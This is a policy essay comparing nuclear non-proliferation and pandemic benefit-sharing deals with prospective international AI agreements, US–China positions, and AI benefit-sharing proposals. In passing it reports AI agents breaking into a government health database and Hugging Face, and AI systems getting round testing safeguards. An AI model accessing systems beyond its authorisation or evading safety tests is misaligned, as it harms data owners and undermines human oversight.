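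Access may even have worked against restraint. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and reported in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. The correlation does not prove that the help caused the programmes, since some countries may have sought it because they already wanted a bomb. But India's Canadian reactor shows how civilian help can lead to a weapons programme.

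The help itself has been modest. In recent years, the IAEA has asked its members for roughly €90 million a year in voluntary contributions for technical cooperation with about 150 countries and territories, or around €600,000 for each. The money pays for useful work such as training in radiotherapy and controlling crop pests with sterilised insects. Nuclear power has spread much less widely, to about 30 countries, of which South Africa is the only one in Africa. This is mostly because reactors cost billions and need a strong electricity grid, and export controls explain little of it. For the same reasons, a right to buy a reactor or 100,000 AI chips is worth little to a country such as Malawi.

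### Why the review conferences failed

NPT members review the treaty roughly every five years. Six of the eleven conferences have failed to agree on an outcome. (The 1995 conference also produced no agreed review, but it extended the treaty indefinitely.)

| Failed conference | Main point of disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1980 | A nuclear test ban and the slow pace of disarmament |
| 1990 | A nuclear test ban |
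| 2005 | The agenda, including the status of earlier disarmament promises |
| 2015 | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | Iran |

None of the six broke down mainly over access to peaceful technology. The earlier failures were about disarmament, the other thing non-nuclear states were supposed to get, and the three most recent were about regional conflicts. Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. When the conference president asked for agreement on at least a procedural text, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according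 to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The disputes that end a conference may not be the only reason it fails. In Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, a researcher who attended the 2026 conference recalls that the clashes over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022 hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else in 2026, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Those powers can point out that the world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from some 70,000 in 1986. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and the final draft called only for "constructive dialogue".

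The NPT stays in force after a failed conference. Its history suggests that countries will join and remain in an unequal bargain if they have good security reasons, even when the promised benefits are small. It gives much less support to the idea that access persuaded them.

### Viruses as a bargaining asset

When a country finds a new virus, vaccine developers need samples quickly. BIICL, a legal research institute in London, explains that states have sovereign rights over pathogens isolated on their territory and can set conditions for access. Indonesia used this power in 2007 when it stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford.

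Four years later, WHO members adopted a framework for pandemic flu. Companies that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories pay a combined $28 million a year towards preparedness, and vaccine makers sign contracts promising the WHO part of their output in a pandemic. The payments have been fairly reliable. No flu pandemic has occurred since, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver the vaccines, or whether their home governments would let them.

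COVID-19 showed what can happen without such contracts. Companies began producing vaccines 66 days after a Chinese scientist posted the virus's genetic sequence online, according to *Pathogen Sharing* (Fletcher, 2023). By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, shipped fewer than half of the 2 billion doses it had aimed to supply that year. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, whose largest manufacturer was supposed to be COVAX's main supplier, held back exports during its own epidemic. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments responded with travel bans.

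The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 is a broader attempt to get countries a return on their biological resources. A company that wants to study a plant or microbe from a member country may need that country's consent and has to agree to share any benefits. Nobody has a reliable total of what countries have received, because the benefits pass through separate contracts, many of them confidential. Governments have published thousands of certificates under the protocol showing that users had permission, but the certificates don't show whether anyone was paid.

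Publicly disclosed payments tend to be small. In 2019, for example, South Africa's rooibos industry agreed to pay the Khoi and San peoples 1.5 percent of the price farmers receive for the tea, in recognition of their traditional knowledge. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand, or roughly $700,000.

### A fifth of the vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement is more specific about what countries should receive. Under Article 12, which The World and Japan Database (2025) reproduces, each participating manufacturer signs a binding contract with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer aims to provide the WHO with 20 percent of its production of vaccines, medicines and tests for the disease. It donates at least 10 percent of its production and reserves the rest of the 20 percent for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO then distributes the products according to public health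 risk and need.

The percentages apply to production in real time, so a company could not serve its rich customers first and send the WHO its share a year later. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had signed such contracts, the WHO would have had a claim on about 2.2 billion doses, more than twice what COVAX shipped. But the agreement covers only "participating" manufacturers, and it sets no percentage for health emergencies short of a pandemic.

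Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and they cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. This gives developing countries more leverage than they had under the NPT, where most states accepted firm duties in exchange for vague promises, but it also delays the rest of the agreement. Americo Zampetti, the EU's chief negotiator, complained that the annex was holding the whole agreement hostage (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*).

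Suppose a laboratory in Kinshasa finds a new virus. Under the African bloc's "federated" model, DR Congo or a regional centre would keep the sample and the raw data. A Belgian vaccine company would have to accept that centre's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before it saw the sequence. Under the EU's "hybrid" model, DR Congo could choose between several ways of sharing, including an open database, and the company's obligations could depend on who it was and what it did with the data.

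Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, points out that the two models both use a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, identifiers that trace a sequence to its source, and binding contracts. They differ mainly on who holds the data and when a user starts to owe something. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that requiring full contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow science and drive users out of the system. Algeria, speaking for the African bloc, said in November that countries would not trust "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

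The drug industry supports the reserved share of production and had offered a similar one itself. In its *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (2026), the industry's international federation, IFPMA, opposes mandatory payments and restrictions on data. It also says the main bottlenecks have consistently been financing, regulation and delivery, "not supply". That claim is hard to reconcile with early 2021, when COVAX had far fewer doses than it had planned to ship.

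Part of this dispute is factual. If studies showed that contracts did not slow research, the EU would lose one of its best arguments. A distributional dispute would remain, because companies would still rather not pay and poor countries would still want doses. One developing-country delegate, who did not question how dangerous the pathogens were, told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that countries could not accept a duty to share pathogens while rich countries refused contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak.

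By January 2026 the United States, which was leaving the WHO, had signed 15 bilateral deals offering aid and commercial agreements in exchange for samples and outbreak data, according to *Pandemic Agreement on Hold* (Morich, 2026). The deals give the United States a better alternative to a multilateral agreement. They may also leave its partners less free to withhold samples in support of the African bloc.

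WHO members missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. A ninth round of talks ended in November without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March, before the World Health Assembly meets in May 2027.

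### What can a country withhold?

Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding pathogen samples gives countries no reliable leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. Suppose a virus has reached ten countries and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing to share it without a contract. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so a company will probably find a source. Pakistan's delegate replied in November that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access to it. The difference matters most in the first days of an outbreak, when perhaps only one country has the virus.

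In AI, most governments have even less to withhold. Developers have already copied much of the world's public text, so a country that restricts its data now can affect only future models. The exceptions are chip suppliers such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, and perhaps DR Congo with its cobalt. In the nuclear talks, countries such as Sweden and West Germany had influence because they could have built bombs, whereas Bangladesh cannot threaten to train a frontier model.

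Love suggests a different source of leverage, a government's power to decide which products companies may sell. A health ministry could make approval of a vaccine depend on the manufacturer's contract with the WHO, without proving whose virus the company used. Governments could set similar conditions for selling AI services. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could probably get something in return for access to its market. Malawi would have to negotiate as part of a bloc, since a developer could do without Malawian customers.

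AI access is in one way a better side payment than vaccines, because a developer can usually serve extra users without taking the model away from anyone else. In a pandemic, a dose that goes to Malawi is a dose that Germany does not get, so sharing is hardest when the need is greatest. However, a supplier can cut off a hosted model, as users of Fable 5 found in June 2026, whereas it cannot take back a delivered vaccine. A downloaded copy would avoid that problem, but the recipient could use it for a purpose the supplier never intended, as India did with its reactor.

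### Counting plutonium and counting models

Nuclear inspectors can check restraint partly by bookkeeping. For a given period, the material missing from a plant is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 left. If inspectors find only 510, then 10 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so it would want an explanation. Even this simple check is difficult in a large plant, because a measurement error of 1 percent on 520 kilograms is more than 5 kilograms.

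The method fails for software because someone can steal a copy of a model without removing the original, then make more copies within minutes. Chips are more like plutonium, since only a few factories make them and each chip has a physical location. But the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the lower end, so nobody yet has an accurate count. Even if inspectors found every chip, they would still have to work out whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or answering questions from hospitals.

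## What has stood in the way of AI agreements so far?

An obstacle can stop an AI agreement only if it keeps out a government whose participation the agreement needs. A limit on training frontier models would work just as well without Barbados, where nobody trains them, but would achieve little without the United States. Whether an objection blocks an agreement therefore depends on which government raises it and what the agreement is for.

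### Whose consent does an agreement need?

A limit on frontier training would require the participation of the United States and probably China, which together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. The United States could restrict its own companies without China for roughly as long as its lead lasted, but nobody knows how long that would be. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in April, American models led Chinese ones by less than three percentage points in performance, so American companies might lose their lead within months if they alone were limited.

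The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, could not stop Washington and Beijing from signing such a limit, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it without the three countries' sales records. The companies could also slow down without waiting for governments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio told the council in September, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Competition law and foreign rivals make that harder than his remark suggests.

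A limit on open-weight models is easier to break, because a single company can make a strong model available to everyone by releasing it. The limit must therefore include every country that has such a company. China could block it alone, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and France, where the developer Mistral is based, could at least weaken it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more open-source cooperation at the Security Council, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encouraged open models, so neither of the main powers is asking for this limit.

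A ban on a particular misuse of AI, such as developing biological weapons, does not depend on any particular country. Hardly any government would claim a right to do this, and a 1972 convention already forbids the weapons themselves. According to Xinhua, Amodei told the Council that all countries could support narrow bans of this kind. He also proposed systems for verifying commitments, and common testing standards with a way to notify others of serious incidents. However, a ban addressed to governments does little about a criminal with a downloaded model. To address that threat, governments would have to regulate developers, and it would again matter which countries those developers belong to.

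Incident reporting relies on the country where an incident starts. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts. According to a headline in The News International, Australia had found out only months later. Australia could sign reporting agreements and still not learn of such incidents unless the United States or OpenAI reported them.

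| Agreement | Who can block it | Who else matters | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on frontier training | The United States, and China once its developers are close enough | Chip suppliers and countries with large data centres | No draft under negotiation |
| Limit on open-weight models | Any country with a strong open-weight developer, above all China | Countries where people keep copies | No draft under negotiation |
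| Ban on a specific misuse | Nobody outright | Countries whose developers have weak safeguards | Proposals, and older treaties on the weapons |
| Incident reporting | The country where the incident starts | Countries that suffer the damage | A US–China channel, agreed in September |

### What can other countries withhold?

The EU can withhold access to its market. Its AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they trained it, so developers in California follow European rules. But a government that worries about its own industry may hesitate to use this power. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues.

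Chinese minerals have already influenced American policy. In 2025 China responded to US tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. That November, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presented a Chinese promise to remove the controls as part of "a massive victory". A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the trade that followed, in which Washington eased controls on some AI chips and Beijing suspended its mineral controls until November 2026.

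DR Congo's cobalt gives it much less influence over AI. Most cobalt goes into batteries, so a shortage would affect carmakers long before it affected data centres. When DR Congo stopped exporting cobalt for almost eight months in 2025 to raise the price, AI companies kept building data centres.

Countries that host data centres can help a foreign developer get around a limit. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent, which suggests that those sites make a difference. The hosts' position is still weak, because most of the chips are American and the US government can attach conditions to them.

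Developing countries have most of the votes in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly can create institutions such as the scientific panel and embarrass a government that stays out, but it cannot oblige anyone to limit AI. The Security Council can, though the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its resolutions.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but required nothing of its signatories. These included the United States, China, India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group without China supported government testing of new models before release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become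 severe. China took part but did not sign.

France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and shifted its theme from safety to action. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was following the United States, which the British government denied. Neither government asked for money or access. The statement contained hardly any safety commitments, so their refusals are weak evidence of how either would have responded to one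 with serious commitments.

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025 without a vote. Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* calls the decision unanimous, but at the UN this may mean only that no government insisted on a vote. A month later, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that Washington argued the UN was the wrong place to manage the technology and countries should keep control of their own policies. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* traces these objections to the AI Action Plan's complaints about "burdensome regulations" and Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration preferred to set standards by spreading American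 technology.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. Another 72 of the 193 member states were absent or did not vote, so the panel had less support than the margin suggests. American opposition had hardened while the evidence of risk had, if anything, grown stronger.

In the same month Kratsios led the US delegation to a summit in New Delhi and again said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). New India Abroad reports that he urged other countries to adopt "real AI sovereignty", which meant national systems built on American technology. When the summit closed, the United States nevertheless joined more than 80 countries, including China and Britain, in endorsing a declaration whose commitments were all voluntary.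 Neither the panel that the United States opposed nor the declaration it endorsed could bind it, and the most obvious difference between them is that the UN runs the panel.

American officials have been fairly open about this distinction. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but willing to work more closely with other countries on particular threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

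### September 2026 at the UN

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards. The signatories called for mandatory tests and for countries to share incident reports, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). There were 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

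Neither the United States nor China signed the appeal, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) therefore doubts that it will lead to global rules. The Netherlands has more power than the other signatories because ASML is Dutch, so it could make a limit on chips very effective. But it had joined Pax Silica, the American-led chip alliance, in June, and would presumably find it awkward to use ASML against the United States.

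Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" to control AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it ..." he said. Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of bypassing the UN in "a race with no ethical boundaries".

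Emmanuel Macron's speech showed that Europe wants both to cooperate on AI and to compete in it. He wanted every region to be able to audit the models it uses and called for cooperation on AI in defence, space and cybersecurity. He also wanted every region to have its own computing power and large language models, and said France intended to join the race to develop frontier AI. A government that hopes to catch up has reason to support inspections, which would apply first to the leaders, and less reason to support a freeze.

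*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, sets out the positions of the five permanent members at the Security Council's meeting on 23 September. France's foreign minister said that AI should develop no faster than people's ability to understand and control its risks, and wanted common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary said that countries would get AI's full benefits only with regulation. Kratsios, for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must stay in control of AI but said each state should choose its own controls. Fu Cong, for China, asked for equal attention to development and security.

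Fu also warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International. China risks little by recommending shared governance while the United States refuses it, because Beijing has not had to decide whether to let foreign inspectors into Alibaba's data centres. China may also object to another country's hegemony mainly because it is in second place itself.

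### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to more with each other than their speeches at the UN suggest. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails and sales of Nvidia chips in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails, but The Next Web pointed out that neither government had said on the record what the guardrails would cover.

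After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought working groups could stop problems from escalating.

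US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China dialogue would also let the two sides exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that "minimum guardrails" would be good, but Trump said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation to control the technology.

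The most specific result from Shenzhen was an understanding that neither country should let AI launch a major military operation without human involvement. Bessent said this had nothing to do with competition, which is probably why the leaders could agree on it. Neither gave up chips, models or its position in the race. Neither government can see into the other's command posts, but this did not prevent agreement, because a government can safely promise what it means to do anyway, even if the other side might break its promise. Promising to stop training is not safe in the same way, because the side that kept the promise could fall behind.

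### Four questions about each refusal

The same questions can be put to every government that turned something down. Did it dispute the risk? Would accepting the risk have changed its position? Did it ask for terms that access or money could meet? Would rivalry, sovereignty, verification or domestic industry explain the refusal better? The answers to the second question are the least certain, since they concern something that did not happen. (The table includes Pakistan's warning about "gatekeeping", which was a reservation rather than a refusal.)

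| Refusal | Disputed the risk? | Would accepting it have changed the position? | Asked for access or money? | Better explanation | Evidence and its strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Paris 2025 | Partly | Possibly | No | Domestic industry, rivalry | Moderate: Vance's speech |
| United Kingdom, Paris 2025 | No | No, it already accepted it | No | Dislike of the text, perhaps ties with Washington | Weak: a short official statement |
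| United States, UN panel, February 2026 | Not in its speech | Probably not | No | Sovereignty, rivalry | Strong: reasons given at the vote and repeated elsewhere |
| United States, UN meetings, September 2026 | Yes, Trump did | Perhaps | No | Disbelief, sovereignty, rivalry | Strong that all three matter, weak on which was decisive |
| Russia, Security Council, September 2026 | No | Probably not | No | Sovereignty | Moderate: one speech |
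| China, absent from the Finnish–Norwegian appeal | No | Probably not | No known request | Rivalry, or dislike of joining someone else's plan | Very weak: silence, and it may not have been asked |
| Pakistan, on pacing, September 2026 | No | No, it already accepted much of it | Partly | Distribution | Moderate: a clear speech, but no treaty to apply it to |

Only Pakistan raised a complaint that access to AI might settle, and Pakistan cannot block a limit on frontier training. The United States can block one, but it asked for nothing that a fund or a data centre would provide. This seriously weakens any claim that the quarrel between rich and poor countries has prevented agreement so far.

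The table cannot show what would happen in a negotiation over real limits, because governments don't demand concessions for signing a declaration that requires nothing of them. Verification is also missing from the fourth answer, probably because no government has got far enough to ask how inspectors would check a training limit. Its absence from the record does not make it unimportant, as was also true in early arms control.

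The change of American president offers a rough test of how much belief in AI's dangers matters. Biden's government had the same companies and the same lead to protect as Trump's. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, set up an institute to test frontier models and talked to China about AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Trump's government refused to sign the Paris statement and opposed the UN panel. Differences in outlook, including belief in the danger, therefore seem to affect whether a government supports declarations and scientific panels.

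Views about AI risk may matter less for hard limits. Biden's government never proposed an international cap on training, and it tightened controls on chip exports to China. The comparison is imperfect, because the evidence of danger was weaker in 2024 than it is now and the two governments disagreed about much besides AI. Still, it suggests that a president can accept the risk of catastrophe and put the American lead first.

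Sovereignty explains the American record better than a general dislike of restrictions does, because the administration accepts some restraint if Washington decides when to apply it. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models and set up a scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues stress that the scheme is voluntary and rules out licensing.

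Domestic industry is a weaker explanation for September than it was for Paris. Altman and Amodei, who run two of the companies with the most to lose, were asking for government help to slow down together. Chipmakers and data-centre builders had different interests. Share prices slipped on 14 September as investors considered a slower build-out, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That day, Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, agreed with Trump by telephone that people were too alarmed about AI.

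### The president's disbelief

On 14 September Trump dismissed the idea that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity as a "HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His remarks came two days after Amodei's essay on pacing and two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Trump's statement is the best evidence against treating AI diplomacy as mainly a fight over shares, because the leader whose consent matters most does not accept the risk assessment that others want him to act on. In the earlier example, states A and B each avoid a loss of 8 units through restraint that costs 11 in total. If A's president thinks the danger is only a tenth as likely as the example assumes, restraint looks worth 0.8 units to A. The perceived benefit to both states is then 8.8 units, which is less than the cost, so no division of the cost could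 satisfy both. A's president would have to think the danger more likely before bargaining over shares could help.

Economic and political interests may have encouraged Trump's disbelief. In the same series of posts, he said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies. These are reasons to wish the danger were imaginary, not evidence that it is. He compared the warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. Opponents of climate policy have often questioned the science when they disliked what the policy would cost.

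Other evidence weighs against interests as the explanation. Biden had the same national lead to protect, yet he signed a declaration about catastrophic harm. Altman and Amodei say the danger is real even though they would lose sales from a slowdown, but regulation might also benefit them by protecting their companies from newer competitors. Trump has electoral reasons to sound worried, since the Associated Press reports that AI has become a political liability. If he were simply following his interests, he might have chosen a more reassuring word than "hoax".

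His government's conduct suggests that his disbelief does not extend to every AI risk. It removed Anthropic's models from sale because it feared misuse, and Trump boasted that he had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Eleven days after the "hoax" post, the White House announced the incident channel with China. A sincere sceptic about AI takeover could support both measures to stop hackers and avoid misunderstandings, but so could someone who privately feared a takeover and did not want to give up what restraint would require. The two would differ only if the United States were offered a limit on training that protected its lead and required it to give up very little, because the sceptic would still see no point in signing.

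If disbelief in the risks and rivalry between countries would each be enough to prevent a limit on training, removing only one of them would not produce a limit. Trump might come to accept everything in Bengio's reports and still refuse to stop for fear of Xi.

### The contest over who leads

A poor country's demand for access to AI and the American wish to stay ahead of China are both about distribution, but they call for different remedies. A developer can give Bangladesh access to a model without taking it away from Belgium, but China can move into first place only by displacing the United States.

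Suppose the lead is worth 10 units to the country that holds it and -10 to its rival, and being level is worth 0 to both. Both also agree that in an unrestrained race each would lose 8 units in expected disasters. One pact would freeze the ranking, while another would set a ceiling at which the follower could draw level. Each side's gain from a pact depends on how likely the follower would have been to overtake the leader without it.

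| Chance that the follower overtakes without a pact | Freeze (leader / follower) | Ceiling (leader / follower) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +9 / +7 | −1 / +17 |
| 20% | +12 / +4 | +2 / +14 |
| 50% | +18 / −2 | +8 / +8 |

If both sides put the follower's chance of winning the race at 20 percent, both prefer either pact to racing, but the leader wants the freeze and the follower wants the ceiling. Their dispute is purely distributional, because they agree on the facts. Agreement is harder if they expect different results from the race. Even if their fears about the technology are identical, a leader who puts the chance at 5 percent will refuse the ceiling and a follower who puts it at 50 percent will refuse the freeze, so they will agree to neither.

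Washington and Beijing could easily hold such different expectations. An American official may look at chip factories and think China has little chance, while a Chinese official may look at the small gap between the two countries' models and think the race is open. The UN panel could hardly settle this disagreement without military data.

A side payment could still rescue the freeze. The leader expects to gain 9 units from it and the follower expects to lose 2, so a transfer of between 2 and 9 units would leave both better off by their own estimates. The payment could not be something that helped the follower catch up, such as advanced chips. Lower tariffs would qualify, and in Shenzhen the two governments were already discussing cuts on about $60 billion of trade. But many of those goods are farm products and holiday decorations, and Xi would probably want much more for giving up China's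 chance to lead in AI.

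## Could sharing access and gains secure an agreement?

A transfer of 2 units from state A would persuade state B to sign pact 1, the lopsided draft that it refused in the earlier example. Under pact 1, A gains 6 units and B loses 1. With the transfer, A gains 4 and B gains 1, the same result as under pact 2. Real governments could compensate each other with money, chips or access to models, and several proposals for this already exist. Most began as development policy, so they would not necessarily work as compensation for restraint.

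*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups the options by what a country would receive: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or part of the money made from AI. The table lists the main proposals, along with a treaty that would trade chips for regulation.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would receive | What they would get |
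|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | Governments, foundations and perhaps technology companies, all voluntarily | Developing countries, starting with those that have the least AI capacity | Grants for skills, data and computing power |
| Shared compute pools | Member governments, donors and companies | Researchers and firms in the member countries | Time on shared chips |
| Guaranteed hosted access | AI developers, or governments that subsidise them | Users in the countries covered | Use of a model on the developer's servers |
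| Open-weight release | The developer, in lost sales | Anyone with the chips to run the model | A permanent copy |
| Windfall Clause | AI companies with enormous profits | Whoever the clause names, possibly everyone | Cash |
| Tax on AI use | Users or suppliers, depending on who absorbs the tax | Governments of the countries where people use AI | Revenue |
| Chip treaty modelled on the NPT | Mostly the buyers, who still pay for their chips | Countries with certified regulation | Permission to import |

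### Money and machines

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, António Guterres called for a fund to help developing countries get better access to AI, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI* (2026). In his speech, which the United Nations published, he said the $3 billion target was "less than one per cent" of one technology company's annual revenue.

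The plan comes from the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the General Assembly that sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have very little AI expertise, weak infrastructure and usually no national strategy. To reach tier 1, they need a minimum of computing power, data and skills, and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. With an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund could bring a group of countries to tier 1 in two to four years, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

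UNCTAD counted 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. If they shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $25 million, enough for roughly 800 H100 chips with nothing left for other expenses. That many chips could transform a university's research but would not make a country independent of foreign suppliers. The UN report therefore recommends that the poorest countries combine a little local computing power with cloud services.

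By early December 2026 the UN did not appear to have announced any pledges to the fund. Guterres, its main advocate, leaves office at the end of the month, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* reproduces the request that led to the report. In it, member states asked only for "voluntary" options, so nobody would owe the fund anything. One option is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, it would take $2 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion.

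The fund would tie some grants to progress in building AI capacity. A government could take the money and still reject every limit on AI, as B did when it could have its data centre without signing.

Shared compute pools would make a small budget go further. Ten countries that each need 1,000 chips for one month a year could share 1,000 and take turns, instead of buying 10,000 that sit idle for the other eleven months. Participants in a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November proposed regional pools of this kind, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also called for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The two requests could form a bargain, though Xinhua does not report that anyone made one conditional on the other.

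Countries sharing a pool of chips would need a way to decide who goes first when two want them in the same month. Fabro Steibel, who runs a Brazilian institute for technology and society, suggested copying Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Separate groups would manage the money, decide what to buy, and decide how to distribute it. In the discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), a Canadian official mentioned $10 million for a network to make access to compute more equal. An OpenAI representative pointed out that rich countries were short of computing power too. This weakens the comparison with Gavi, because a pool would have to bid for chips against companies such as Google and Microsoft.

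### Models, rented or copied

When Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Developers could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, but users elsewhere might pretend to be in a country such as Ethiopia to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise subscriptions, particularly to their own companies' models.

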